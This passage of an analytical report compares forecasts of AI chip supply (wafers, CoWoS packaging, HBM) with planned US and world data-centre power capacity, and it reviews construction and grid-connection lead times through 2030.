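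Dean calls his total "available" but builds it from yearly output, so it is more comparable to chips sold than to chips in service. The table shows both, in millions of H100-equivalents, assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and service.

| Date | Dean's figure | Sold | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 3.6–5.0 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 | 5.0–6.9 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 12–16 |
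| Mid-2026 | 27 | 33 | 20–26 |

Dean published in April 2025, so the first two rows test his starting point and the others test his forecast. The 27 million figure lies on his growth curve between 18 and 40 million. The 33 million figure is the 12.6 million sold by mid-2025 multiplied by the 2.6-fold growth that *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports for the following year.

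Dean overestimated the initial stock of chips and then underestimated growth, judging by chips sold. He estimated that 4 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's data, which omit some makers for that period, show about 1.6 million. He forecast output of 11 million for 2025, but buyers received about 13 million. His total for the end of 2025 looks so accurate because the two errors partly cancelled out.

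Sales in the first half of 2026 averaged about 6.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 46 million by the end of 2026, with 33 to 40 million in service. Sales have probably grown since then, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPU chips with Google, doubled its TPU shipments in the third quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents. Dean's figure of 40 million for the end of 2026 is therefore probably low for chips sold and close for chips in service. To reach his 100 million by the end of 2027, the total sold would have to grow 2.1-fold a year from mid-2026, which is slower than it grew over the past year.

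Epoch AI's sales figures also contain errors, because it mostly infers chip numbers from revenue and estimated prices. Its model estimates that Nvidia sold 2.5 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said 3 million. For the previous generation, the model's estimate is 4.3 million and Nvidia's figure is 4 million. Using Nvidia's numbers would raise the total by about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, which doesn't change the comparison.

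Epoch AI's 2024 forecast is harder to test before 2030, but its assumption about wafers already looks too low. By Epoch AI's later estimates, the world made about 2.5 million wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. Part of the increase came from idle production lines restarting, and part may reflect higher wafer prices, which Epoch AI treats as fixed. Even so, at the rate of late 2025 the world would reach 10 million wafers, the bottom of the forecast's range for 2030, around the end of 2026.

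### Packaging and memory in 2025

Both forecasts were right about what would limit AI chip supply in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. At those shares, there were enough wafers to make about eight times as many AI chips, but only enough packaging capacity to make at most about a tenth more.

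AI can use a high share of an input that isn't scarce. Little besides AI chips uses HBM, and Epoch AI measures HBM supply by what the makers sold, so AI's share would be near 90% even if there were a glut. The packaging figure is better evidence of scarcity because it compares use with capacity. Epoch AI also reported in 2024 that makers had already sold nearly all their HBM output until 2026, which is separate evidence that memory was scarce.

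### Why wafers ran short in 2026

By March 2026, 3-nanometre wafers were one of the biggest constraints on AI chips, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that demand had outstripped supply and that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that on 4 December, at the start of construction of TSMC's fifth Arizona plant, he joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." AMD's chief executive followed him on stage and asked for more wafers.

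The main cause was that AI chips moved to a node that was already busy. Nvidia made its Blackwell chips on a 4-nanometre process, part of TSMC's 5-nanometre family. Its next generation, Rubin, uses 3 nanometres, as do the latest chips from Google and Amazon. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), most high-end phone and PC processors had not yet moved on to 2 nanometres, so they needed the same production lines as the AI chips. Chip designers settle most designs one to three years ahead, which makes it hard to switch to Samsung or Intel at short notice.

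Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, including the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. At late-2025 production rates, that is about a quarter of all 3- and 5-nanometre wafers, not counting those for the Blackwell chips still in production.

Dean estimated the overall share well but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because he treated the two nodes as one pool. Doubling his 3% for 2023 twice gives 12% in 2025, the figure Epoch AI later found, and doubling it again gives 24% in 2026. Using a quarter of the pool seemed to leave plenty to spare, but most of that use fell on the 3-nanometre lines.

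AI chips have also become larger. Based on the SemiAnalysis figures, a 3-nanometre wafer yields about six Rubin chips, while a wafer on the older node yields 28 H100s. If each Rubin is six times as fast as an H100, as Dean projected in 2025, a wafer now provides about 38 H100-equivalents, only about a third more than before. Most of the growth in compute therefore has to come from more wafers.

Packaging had expanded much faster. According to figures used by Epoch AI, CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's total capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. By 2026 the company was short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls it must build before it can install equipment.

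Reports disagree about whether packaging is still a limit. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the shortage was easing. But Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found both chip processes and CoWoS packaging short in September, and NDTV carried a report in November that demand for AI chips still exceeded packaging capacity. These accounts are compatible if TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match the wafers it expects to make, as Chiam and colleagues believe it does. Wafers and packaging would then run out at about the same time, and more of one without the other would add few chips.

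### What manufacturers plan for 2027 and 2028

TSMC is building more 3-nanometre plants, and TrendForce expects global capacity at that node to overtake 5 and 4 nanometres combined by the end of 2026. Chiam and colleagues still expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, until about early 2028. New plants cannot help much by then. Wei says an advanced plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to *TSMC*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. On that schedule, the fifth Arizona plant would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

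The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that chipmakers will ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027 and that TSMC will package 86% of them. UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, a Taiwanese news report on the forecast, puts demand for TSMC's CoWoS packaging at about 2.2 million wafers, or 180,000 a month. That implies roughly ten AI chips per CoWoS wafer, or slightly more if some wafers carry other products.

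TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by over 60% by 2027. If capacity rises steadily from 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 160,000 at the end of 2027, it averages 130,000 over 2027, and the adequacy ratio for TSMC's packaging is about 0.7. The size of this gap is very uncertain because analysts may count capacity differently and DIGITIMES may start from a higher base. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage only to begin to ease slightly by 2027.

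Other firms will take some of the work:

- ASE and Amkor, which package chips for other companies, face demand for 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like packaging in 2027, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. The increase comes mainly from server processors by AMD and Nvidia that don't fit on TSMC's full lines. By the end of 2027 ASE could handle 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000.
- Intel has its own method, called EMIB. Amazon plans to use it for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for a new TPU in the first half of 2028.
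- Nvidia is lending or giving billions of dollars to expand an ASE subsidiary's packaging plants, according to an industry executive whom NDTV's report leaves unnamed.
- Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging firm, plans a joint plant with Broadcom in Singapore that could start production in 2028.

TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona. For now it does all its advanced packaging in Asia, and even chips from its American factories go to Taiwan to be finished, so a halt in Taiwan would disrupt the supply of those chips too.

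Memory supply is harder to expand when measured by the number of chips it can equip, because each generation uses more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) per chip. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips and Rubin have 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell, and the planned Rubin Ultra has about four times as much as Rubin. In 2024 Epoch AI cited forecasts that HBM volume would grow 45% a year and demand 60%. If supply grows 45% a year, a 50% increase in memory per chip uses up about a year's growth, so the number of chips stays about the same, though each chip is faster.

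### How much can AI buyers take from other users?

Epoch AI's 2024 upper bound assumed that AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers. Apple had set a precedent by taking about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Nvidia would do something similar but left this out of its main forecast. AI buyers have since taken much of this capacity, so the remaining gain is smaller. Taking everyone else's supply could multiply AI chip output by at most 1 divided by the share of wafers AI already uses.

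| Input | AI's share | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging, 2025 | over 90% | under 1.1 times |
| 3- to 5-nanometre wafers, 2025 | 12% | 8.3 times |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | 1.7 times |
| 3-nanometre wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 1.2 times |

The 2026 and 2027 rows are SemiAnalysis estimates for one node and include server processors and network chips, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2025 row. Still, an analyst who multiplies today's AI output by eight because "AI uses only 12% of wafers" would now greatly overestimate how many of the newest chips could be made. The 5-nanometre family has more room for AI chips, but mostly for older designs.

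Phone makers are the largest remaining source of 3-nanometre wafers, with orders for about 437,000 in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of these to AI would produce about 0.7 million more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7. Either is about 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two months of sales at the early-2026 rate. Moving all of them would yield 14 to 17 million H100-equivalents, somewhat over half a year's sales, if enough packaging and memory were available.

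Some of this is happening without a bidding war. AI demand has driven up memory prices, which makes phones more expensive. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by a little over 10%, which would free some wafers. TSMC also gives AI customers priority because they pay more per wafer and commit to several years of orders. But phone makers still have a strong position. Chen's sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September, and Apple's chief executive expects more than 100 million chips from the Arizona site in 2026.

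Memory makers can move production lines from ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per unit of data, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. Once converted, that capacity would make only 20% to 27% more HBM. Their central expectation was a fall of 10% to 15%, which by the same calculation would make 8% to 16% more, and they believed that memory makers had already planned for it.

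Memory makers may not want to move more production lines to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) either. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* attributes the shift so far to HBM earning several times more per wafer than ordinary memory. Chiam and colleagues found that this advantage had largely disappeared by early 2026. Their account is more convincing, because buyers had agreed HBM prices in advance while the price of ordinary memory rose about 90% in the first quarter alone. If they are right, AI companies will have to pay more for extra HBM in their 2027 contracts.

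## Will there be enough chips to fill the data centres being planned?

The calculations so far start with a need for compute and work out how many chips and gigawatts it requires. An analyst can also start with the data centres that developers say they will build and ask whether factories will make enough chips to fill them. Electricity companies need to know because they have to build capacity for a new data centre years before it opens. A 200-megawatt data centre, now a typical size, needs as much power as 109,000 homes in the state of Georgia on a summer day. The data centre lasts about 15 years, while a gas-fired power station lasts 30 to 40. If the data centre closes early or never opens, other customers usually pay for the unused plant.

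The US data centres in power companies' forecasts would need over 90% of the world's new AI chips from 2025 to 2030, according to *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which calls this unrealistic. The consultancy London Economics International wrote the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group.

### From gigawatts back to chips

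The firm first added up data-centre demand forecasts from grid operators, power companies and public agencies, which together cover 77% of the US electricity system. The combined forecasts show demand rising from a little under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, an increase of 57 GW. The starting figure is far below the 42 GW of US capacity that the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated for 2024, probably because many of the forecasts count only new sites. This gap hardly affects the result, because the calculation uses only the increase.

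Next, the firm estimated how much power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by everything else in the building. It started from the most efficient AI chip of 2023, assumed that computing takes 59% of the power used by the equipment, and added 20% for cooling and power conversion. It also assumed that power per chip would rise by about 3% a year, because newer chips pack more circuits into the same area. Starting from the H100's 700 watts reproduces the firm's result: 700 ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 is about 1,420 watts for 2023, which grows to 1,510 in 2025 and 1,760 in 2030.

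Dividing the yearly growth in demand by these figures gives the number of chips needed, an average of 5.8 million a year or about 35 million in total.

Finally, the firm estimated the world's supply, starting from the 3.85 million data-centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed supply would grow 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year until 2028 and 7.6% a year after that. It published the yearly supply only as a chart, but readers can calculate it from the 2023 total and these rates.

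| Year | Chips made, millions | Power per chip, kW | Demand they could fill, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.1 | 1.51 | 7.7 |
| 2026 | 5.6 | 1.56 | 8.7 |
| 2027 | 6.2 | 1.61 | 9.9 |
| 2028 | 6.8 | 1.65 | 11.2 |
| 2029 | 7.3 | 1.70 | 12.4 |
| 2030 | 7.8 | 1.76 | 13.8 |
| Total | 38.7 | | 63.7 |

The firm's own total is 63 GW, close to the total in the rebuilt table. US demand of 57 GW would take 90% of the firm's total. The firm thought the United States could not get that much, since the country accounted for a little under half of world chip demand. With a 50% share, the adequacy ratio is 63 × 0.5 ÷ 57, or 0.55.

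Many of the firm's choices work against its conclusion, which is appropriate for this kind of test. It used the lowest forecast wherever a forecaster gave a range. It also left out the 23% of the electricity system it had no data for. If demand there grew in proportion, the total would be 74 GW, more than all the world's chips could fill. The 59% figure is the low end of a range that runs to 76%. At 76%, each chip would need less power, so the world's chips would fill only 49 GW and the United States would need 115% of them. Without the 3% yearly rise in power per chip, the US share of the world's chips would be 97%.

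### The growth rate behind the verdict

The firm also tried to be generous about chip output, but it mistakenly relied on growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for cars, phones and washing machines. Its rates average 10.7% a year from 2023 to 2030, which it compared with 6.1% a year over the past decade. The 10.7% is based on forecasts by Deloitte of total semiconductor sales, by IDC of contract chipmakers' revenue, and by an industry association of total wafer capacity.

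AI chip production can grow much faster than the chip industry while it is a small part of it, because manufacturers can shift wafers from other products. AI chips used about 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025 and roughly a quarter in 2026. Better evidence about AI chips was available when the firm published. Epoch AI had calculated from TSMC's forecast in 2024 that the number of AI chips would grow about 35% a year, and Dean had forecast in April 2025 that the chip area produced would grow 65% a year.

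If the power that each year's chips can use starts at the firm's 7.7 GW for 2025 and grows by 35% a year, the six-year total is 111 GW and the US share is 51%. At 50% a year, the total is 160 GW and the share is 36%. The break-even growth rate, at which the share is half, is about 36% a year. Since the firm assumes that power per chip rises by 3% a year, the number of chips would need to grow by about 32% a year, which is slightly less than the rate Epoch AI drew from TSMC's forecast.

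The observed rate has been far higher. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the electrical power they need has grown more slowly because each generation does more work per watt. London Economics International cites two datasets, one on AI chips and one on supercomputers, in which work per watt improved by about 30% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.3 gives 1.9, so the power needed by newly sold chips has been growing by roughly 90% a year. Converting H100-equivalents into gigawatts at a fixed rate would leave out the efficiency gains and give 150%.

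Growth of 90% a year can't continue until 2030. Starting from 7.7 GW, it would create nearly 400 GW of new demand in six years, over three times the current capacity of all the world's data centres. Shortages of packaging, memory and wafers will slow growth long before then. But the conclusion holds even if growth is much slower.

### The starting point

The firm's figure for 2025 was also too low. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* estimates that all AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Using London Economics International's equivalent multiplier of about 2 would lower the estimate to about 24 GW.

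About 6.9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold before 2025. If these need as much power as H100s, they account for about 10 of the 24 GW, leaving 14 or 15 GW for the chips sold in 2025. The 2025 figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the older chips were less efficient than the H100. OpenAI's growth gives a rough check. It added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents and 1.3 GW in 2025. At that ratio, the 13 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide that year would need 13 GW, 1.7 times the firm's figure.

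The difference is partly because the firm counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, leaving out those that Google, Amazon and Huawei design for themselves. Its 2023 count, however, seems too high, because it covers all of Nvidia's data-centre processors, while Epoch AI counts only the main AI chips. The firm's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to about 20 GW, not far below 24 GW. Like Dean, the firm started with too high a figure and then assumed too little growth.

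Counting chips hides much of that growth, because the number of chips can rise modestly from one generation to the next while the silicon and power rise steeply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, which its chief executive counted as 6 million because each contains two processors. Morgan Stanley had estimated Nvidia's 2024 sales at 4 million chips, only slightly more than the 3.76 million of 2023, so the firm had some reason to think its 19% growth for that year was generous.

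The next table shows the share of the world's new chips that the 57 GW would take for different starting points and growth rates. The first column of results uses the firm's own growth rate, which averages about 12% a year in gigawatts.

| Demand that 2025's chips could fill | Firm's growth | 25% a year | 35% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 GW (the firm's figure) | 90% | 66% | 51% | 36% |
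| 10 GW | 69% | 51% | 39% | 27% |
| 13 GW (from sales) | 53% | 39% | 30% | 21% |

With the higher starting point, the share is close to half even if output grows as slowly as the firm assumed. The break-even growth rate drops from 36% to 15% a year.

Sales in 2026 have already gone well past that. At the first half's pace of about 26 million H100-equivalents a year, the new chips need 20 to 26 GW, depending on how much more efficient they are than those of 2025. If output then stayed at that level through 2030, the six-year total would be 113 to 143 GW, and the United States would need 40% to 50% of it.

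The study also treats all 57 GW as demand for AI chips, on the grounds that most large new data centres will be for AI. This assumption raises the estimated share of chips needed. With nothing else changed, that share would fall from 90% to 67% if a quarter of the new capacity did other work, and to half if 44% did.

The firm called its calculation a "sanity check" and didn't intend it as a forecast of chip output. The method is good, and the study gives enough detail for anyone to repeat it with better inputs. Doing so reverses the result. The world will probably make enough chips to fill 57 GW of new US data centres by 2030.

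### BloombergNEF's chip scenario

A year later, BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, did a similar comparison and found the opposite problem. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) contains two scenarios. The base case estimates how many announced projects developers will finish and when, and puts US data-centre capacity at 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The other scenario uses a forecast of AI chip sales by Bloomberg's financial analysts to estimate how much data-centre capacity the chips would fill if there were no other constraints. BloombergNEF treats this as an upper bound.

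The chips would fill up to 325 GW of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, of which BloombergNEF expects 207 GW to be in the United States. That is 63 GW more than it thinks developers will build there, because of limits on energy supply. For 2030 the gap is 42 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026), so the chips would fill about 160 GW of US capacity against the 118 GW in the base case. (Utility Dive reports the 207 GW as total US demand in 2033, while BloombergNEF's own summary describes it as capacity added since 2023.)

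BloombergNEF's scenario doesn't require extreme growth in chip sales. If chips sold by the end of 2025 account for about 30 GW of the scenario's 325 GW, the remaining 295 GW would require average sales of 37 GW a year over eight years, less than twice the rate in early 2026.

The gap depends much more on the US share of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 64% of the world's AI chips by power demand in 2033, or 207 GW of 325 GW. BloombergNEF expects developers to build 144 GW of US data centres, 63 GW less than those chips would need. If the United States got only 44% of the chips, about its share of world data-centre capacity in 2024, it would have just enough data centres for them. If it got half, London Economics International's ceiling, the surplus of chips would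 be under 20 GW.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that the US share of AI chips is rising. Sales to customers outside the United States fell from 69% of its revenue in its 2023 financial year to 56% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they are only a rough guide to where AI chips end up. A higher US share makes it easier to fill American data centres but harder to power all the chips sent there.

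BloombergNEF lists other ways the gap could close. Owners might replace chips sooner, so that new ones go into existing buildings and add less demand. Buyers might order fewer chips, or developers might build at a record pace. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year. At that rate it would connect 100 GW in the ten years to 2035, but the base case requires nearly 150 GW on top of the 47 GW in place at the end of 2025. On-site gas plants would have to supply the other 48 GW. Developers have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only 56% of that capacity has a target date.

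In July 2026 BloombergNEF raised its base-case forecast for 2030 by 52%, from an implied figure of about 78 GW in December, mostly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects. Capacity at the end of 2025 was also 16% higher than BloombergNEF had predicted, although London Economics International had argued that errors in such forecasts all point towards overestimating growth.

BloombergNEF now expects US capacity to grow by 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030. London Economics International's tally of the growth it called unrealistic was 74 GW between 2025 and 2030, scaled up from 77% of the country to all of it. BloombergNEF describes its forecast as relatively conservative, and it sits in the middle of other estimates. The forecast could still be wrong, but an analyst can no longer dismiss growth on this scale on the grounds that the chips won't exist.

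### The IEA's world totals

In the central scenario of its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency counts about 120 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide now and expects another 120 GW by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). The agency based its estimates on shipments of AI servers, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. It also used satellite images to track 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when complete.

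The agency also forecasts annual energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that consumption will double to 1,000 TWh by 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario. That is an average draw of 114 GW, under half of the 240 GW of capacity expected by then. The average is lower because the agency counts capacity as the most a site could draw if it were full of equipment and running at its design limit, while many sites are partly empty and most keep spare equipment for emergencies. Anyone who compares the agency's gigawatts with an estimate based on average consumption could be off by a factor of two.

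Chipmakers could supply an extra 90 GW for AI by 2030 with almost no growth in output. At the sales rate of early 2026, they would make enough chips to fill that capacity in about four years, which is roughly the time available. The 90 GW figure is low partly because the agency has already allowed for shortages. Its report says that bottlenecks in packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". An earlier analysis, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory would last until at least the end of 2027 and said that such limits made more aggressive growth less likely. It also said that growth after 2030 could be faster than its central projection once manufacturers have invested in more capacity.

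A forecast that already accounts for expected chip shortages can't be used to test whether there will be enough chips. The agency's 90 GW is an estimate of what will probably happen given the available chips, grid connections and equipment. Testing whether supply could support a larger scenario would require the agency's assumptions about chip output, not just its result.

The US and world forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Utility Dive reports that S&P expects US data-centre demand to exceed 180 GW in 2030. Growth from 47 GW at the end of 2025 would then be over 130 GW, more than the agency expects for the whole world over a slightly shorter period. Estimates of US capacity in 2030 span about 100 GW. In BloombergNEF's base case, the United States would have about half of the agency's world total for 2030, up from 43% in 2024, which is at least possible.

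### Duplicate requests

London Economics International also doubted the power companies' forecasts for a reason unrelated to chips. Applying for a connection costs little, so a developer that wants one data centre often applies to several power companies and builds wherever it gets the best price and the earliest date. It signs a binding contract only after the power company has told it how much the connection will cost and when it will be ready. Some contracts require the customer to pay for 50% to 85% of the power it reserved even if it doesn't use it, but many of the requests counted in forecasts don't have a contract yet.

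Power companies can't easily spot the duplicates. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, has no way to check whether a project in one company's territory also appears in another's. One of its managers said that data-centre companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". A former Google engineering director estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres under construction, and the president of a gas producer expected developers to build only 10% of announced projects. Regulated power companies also have little reason to be sceptical, since they earn a return on whatever they build.

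S&P Global (2025) reports that customers of AEP, a power company that serves 11 states, had committed to 24 GW of new demand by 2030, 18 GW of it for data centres. Requests came to 190 GW, about eight times the commitments. AEP bases its forecast on the commitments, and its new terms for data centres were already removing duplicate and speculative requests.

Duplication inflates requests much more than it inflates forecasts, because many power companies scale down early requests before planning for them. They have little experience to guide how much to scale them down. The 57 GW in the London Economics study came from forecasts, so dividing it by eight would be a mistake, but nobody knows the right reduction.

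The firm treated the chip shortage as further evidence of duplication, reasoning that if there can't be enough chips, some of the planned data centres must not be real. The shortage has now largely disappeared from the calculation, so it no longer supports that inference, though the direct evidence of duplication is as strong as before. The two arguments are also in tension, because if half of the 57 GW were duplicates, the remaining 28 GW would take only 45% of the firm's own low estimate of chip supply, and there would be no shortage.

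New developers are another reason for doubt. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, which together come to 87 GW, according to BloombergNEF. It concludes that these companies are more likely to run into trouble, not that they will cancel.

Forecasts vary widely depending on how heavily the forecaster discounts proposed data centres. Suppose one forecaster expects few of a region's proposed data centres to be built and electricity demand to grow 4% a year, while another expects most to be built and demand to grow 15% a year. After five years, demand would be about a fifth higher in the first forecast and would have doubled in the second. Forecasters can also discount too heavily. BloombergNEF had expected Texas to have 7.4 GW of data centres by the end of 2025, but the state had 8.9 GW, the largest miss of any region.

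## How does the time frame change the answer?

The supply of an input can grow in time only if its lead time, from the decision to expand until the new supply is usable, is shorter than the time remaining. Forecasts for 2030 and 2033 leave time to build new factories, power stations and grid connections. A scenario set in 2027 leaves almost none, so supply is limited to what companies have already ordered or begun to build.

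### Lead times in 2026

Data-centre buildings are among the quickest inputs to add. Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that tracks energy projects, puts typical construction at 12 to 18 months. IREN, a company that rents out AI computing, told investors that one of its clusters took about 14 months from groundworks to a working system, compared with a global average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt building alone, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Large campuses can take longer. For the sites Epoch AI follows, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

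Epoch AI measures data-centre build times from land clearing, while the satellite survey in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) measures them from foundations and steel. Neither includes the time a developer spends buying land and obtaining permits. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the whole process, from land purchase to delivery, can take more than four years.

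Connecting a data centre to the grid now usually takes longer than constructing it. In 2022 a US data centre could get grid power in 12 to 18 months, but the wait has since grown to four years or more, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. The wait covers the power company's studies and equipment orders, new lines and substations, and regulatory approval. SemiAnalysis puts it at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. The energy analyst Nieboer and his colleagues studied 5,901 completed transmission line upgrades in four markets. The slowest tenth took at least 54 to 62 months from authorisation to service, depending on the market, not counting the applications and studies that come before authorisation.

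Buying equipment is slow too. Large transformers take two to four years to get from most manufacturers, and one small part, the tap-changer bushings, takes three to five. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead. New factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced one in September 2025 that it does not expect to open until 2028.

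GE Vernova has commitments for 116 GW of gas turbines. Nieboer counts 53 GW of these as firm orders and 63 GW as reservations. The firm share fell from about 54% to 46% in a year. Some reservations may never become orders, so a new buyer might get a turbine sooner than the length of the queue suggests.

TSMC says a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full output. Packaging and memory makers rarely publish lead times, so past growth is the best guide to how fast they can expand. In 2024 Epoch AI noted that packaging plants need complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, yet TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025. Memory makers were on course to double or triple their output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, mostly by converting lines that made ordinary memory.

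The last column of the table is a judgement based on these figures. It gives the shortest of four periods (6 months, 18 months, 3 years, 5 years or more) in which a decision made today could add a substantial amount.

| Input | Epoch AI's 2024 figure | 2025–26 figure | New decision adds much within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging lines | capacity up 30–100% a year | capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | 18 months |
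| Memory lines | output up 45% a year | shortage until at least the end of 2027 | 18 months (converted lines) |
| Chip factories | none given | 3–5 years to full output | 5 years or more |
| Data-centre building, site ready | none given | 12–18 months | 18 months |
| Large transformers | up to 2 years | 2–4 years | 3 years |
| Gas turbines, new order | under 2 years for a whole gas plant | 3–4 years | 5 years or more |
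| On-site generation, turbines in hand | none given | under 8 months at the Colossus 2 site | 18 months |
| Grid connection | 5-year average queue, for power plants | 4 years or more, 7–10 in some cities | 5 years or more |
| Transmission lines | about 10 years for a new line | 4.5–5 years for slow upgrades | 5 years or more |

Nothing in the table changes much within six months. In that time, a buyer can outbid others for existing output, switch chips from one use to another, or draw on any stocks it has.

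Power equipment takes longer to get than it did in 2024, at least for buyers without a place in the queue. Epoch AI wrote that year that developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years. A newcomer may now wait more than two years for a gas turbine alone.

### Epoch AI's power estimate and what developers have built since

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 1 to 5 GW of power would be available at one site in 2030, and 2 to 45 GW across linked sites. Its best guess for linked sites was 8 GW. This assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Other computing, growing 8% a year, would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A 26% share of that is about 8 GW.

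Epoch AI thought that a buyer who planned three to five years ahead could get much more power, because power stations cost far less than the chips they supply. A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt, while H100s cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. Paying for all its own power stations and fuel would add only about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, or 40% by 2030. The United States added an average of 25 GW of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI thought that expansion beyond about 100 GW would need unprecedented effort, and it left all such building out of its main estimate because transmission lines, grid queues and politics might delay it.

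Developers have moved faster than that estimate. By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Adding a fifth for cooling and power conversion brings the site to about 1.2 GW, already above the bottom of the 2030 range. The largest campus under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW in total. No campus on the list comes close to 5 GW by 2028.

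Epoch AI had projected that US AI data centres would need 30 GW in 2030. It has since estimated that they will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so demand could reach 30 GW up to three years earlier. Cleanview counts 65 GW of US data centres of all kinds in operation and another 58 GW under construction. If developers finish those, the country will have 123 GW, well above the 90 GW in the 2024 calculation.

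A single developer has benefited less because the assumed share was too high. A 26% share of 20 to 30 GW would give it 5 to 8 GW for a training run in late 2027, while OpenAI's 5–7% share for research and training would give it 1 to 2 GW.

### A 5 GW campus for 2028 or 2031

Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 to build a 5 GW campus, the top of Epoch AI's range for one site. The campus would hold about 9 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power planned for Meta's Hyperion site. That is roughly four months of world sales at the early-2026 rate. It is a lot for one buyer, but the developer could get that many chips over several years, and getting the power would be harder.

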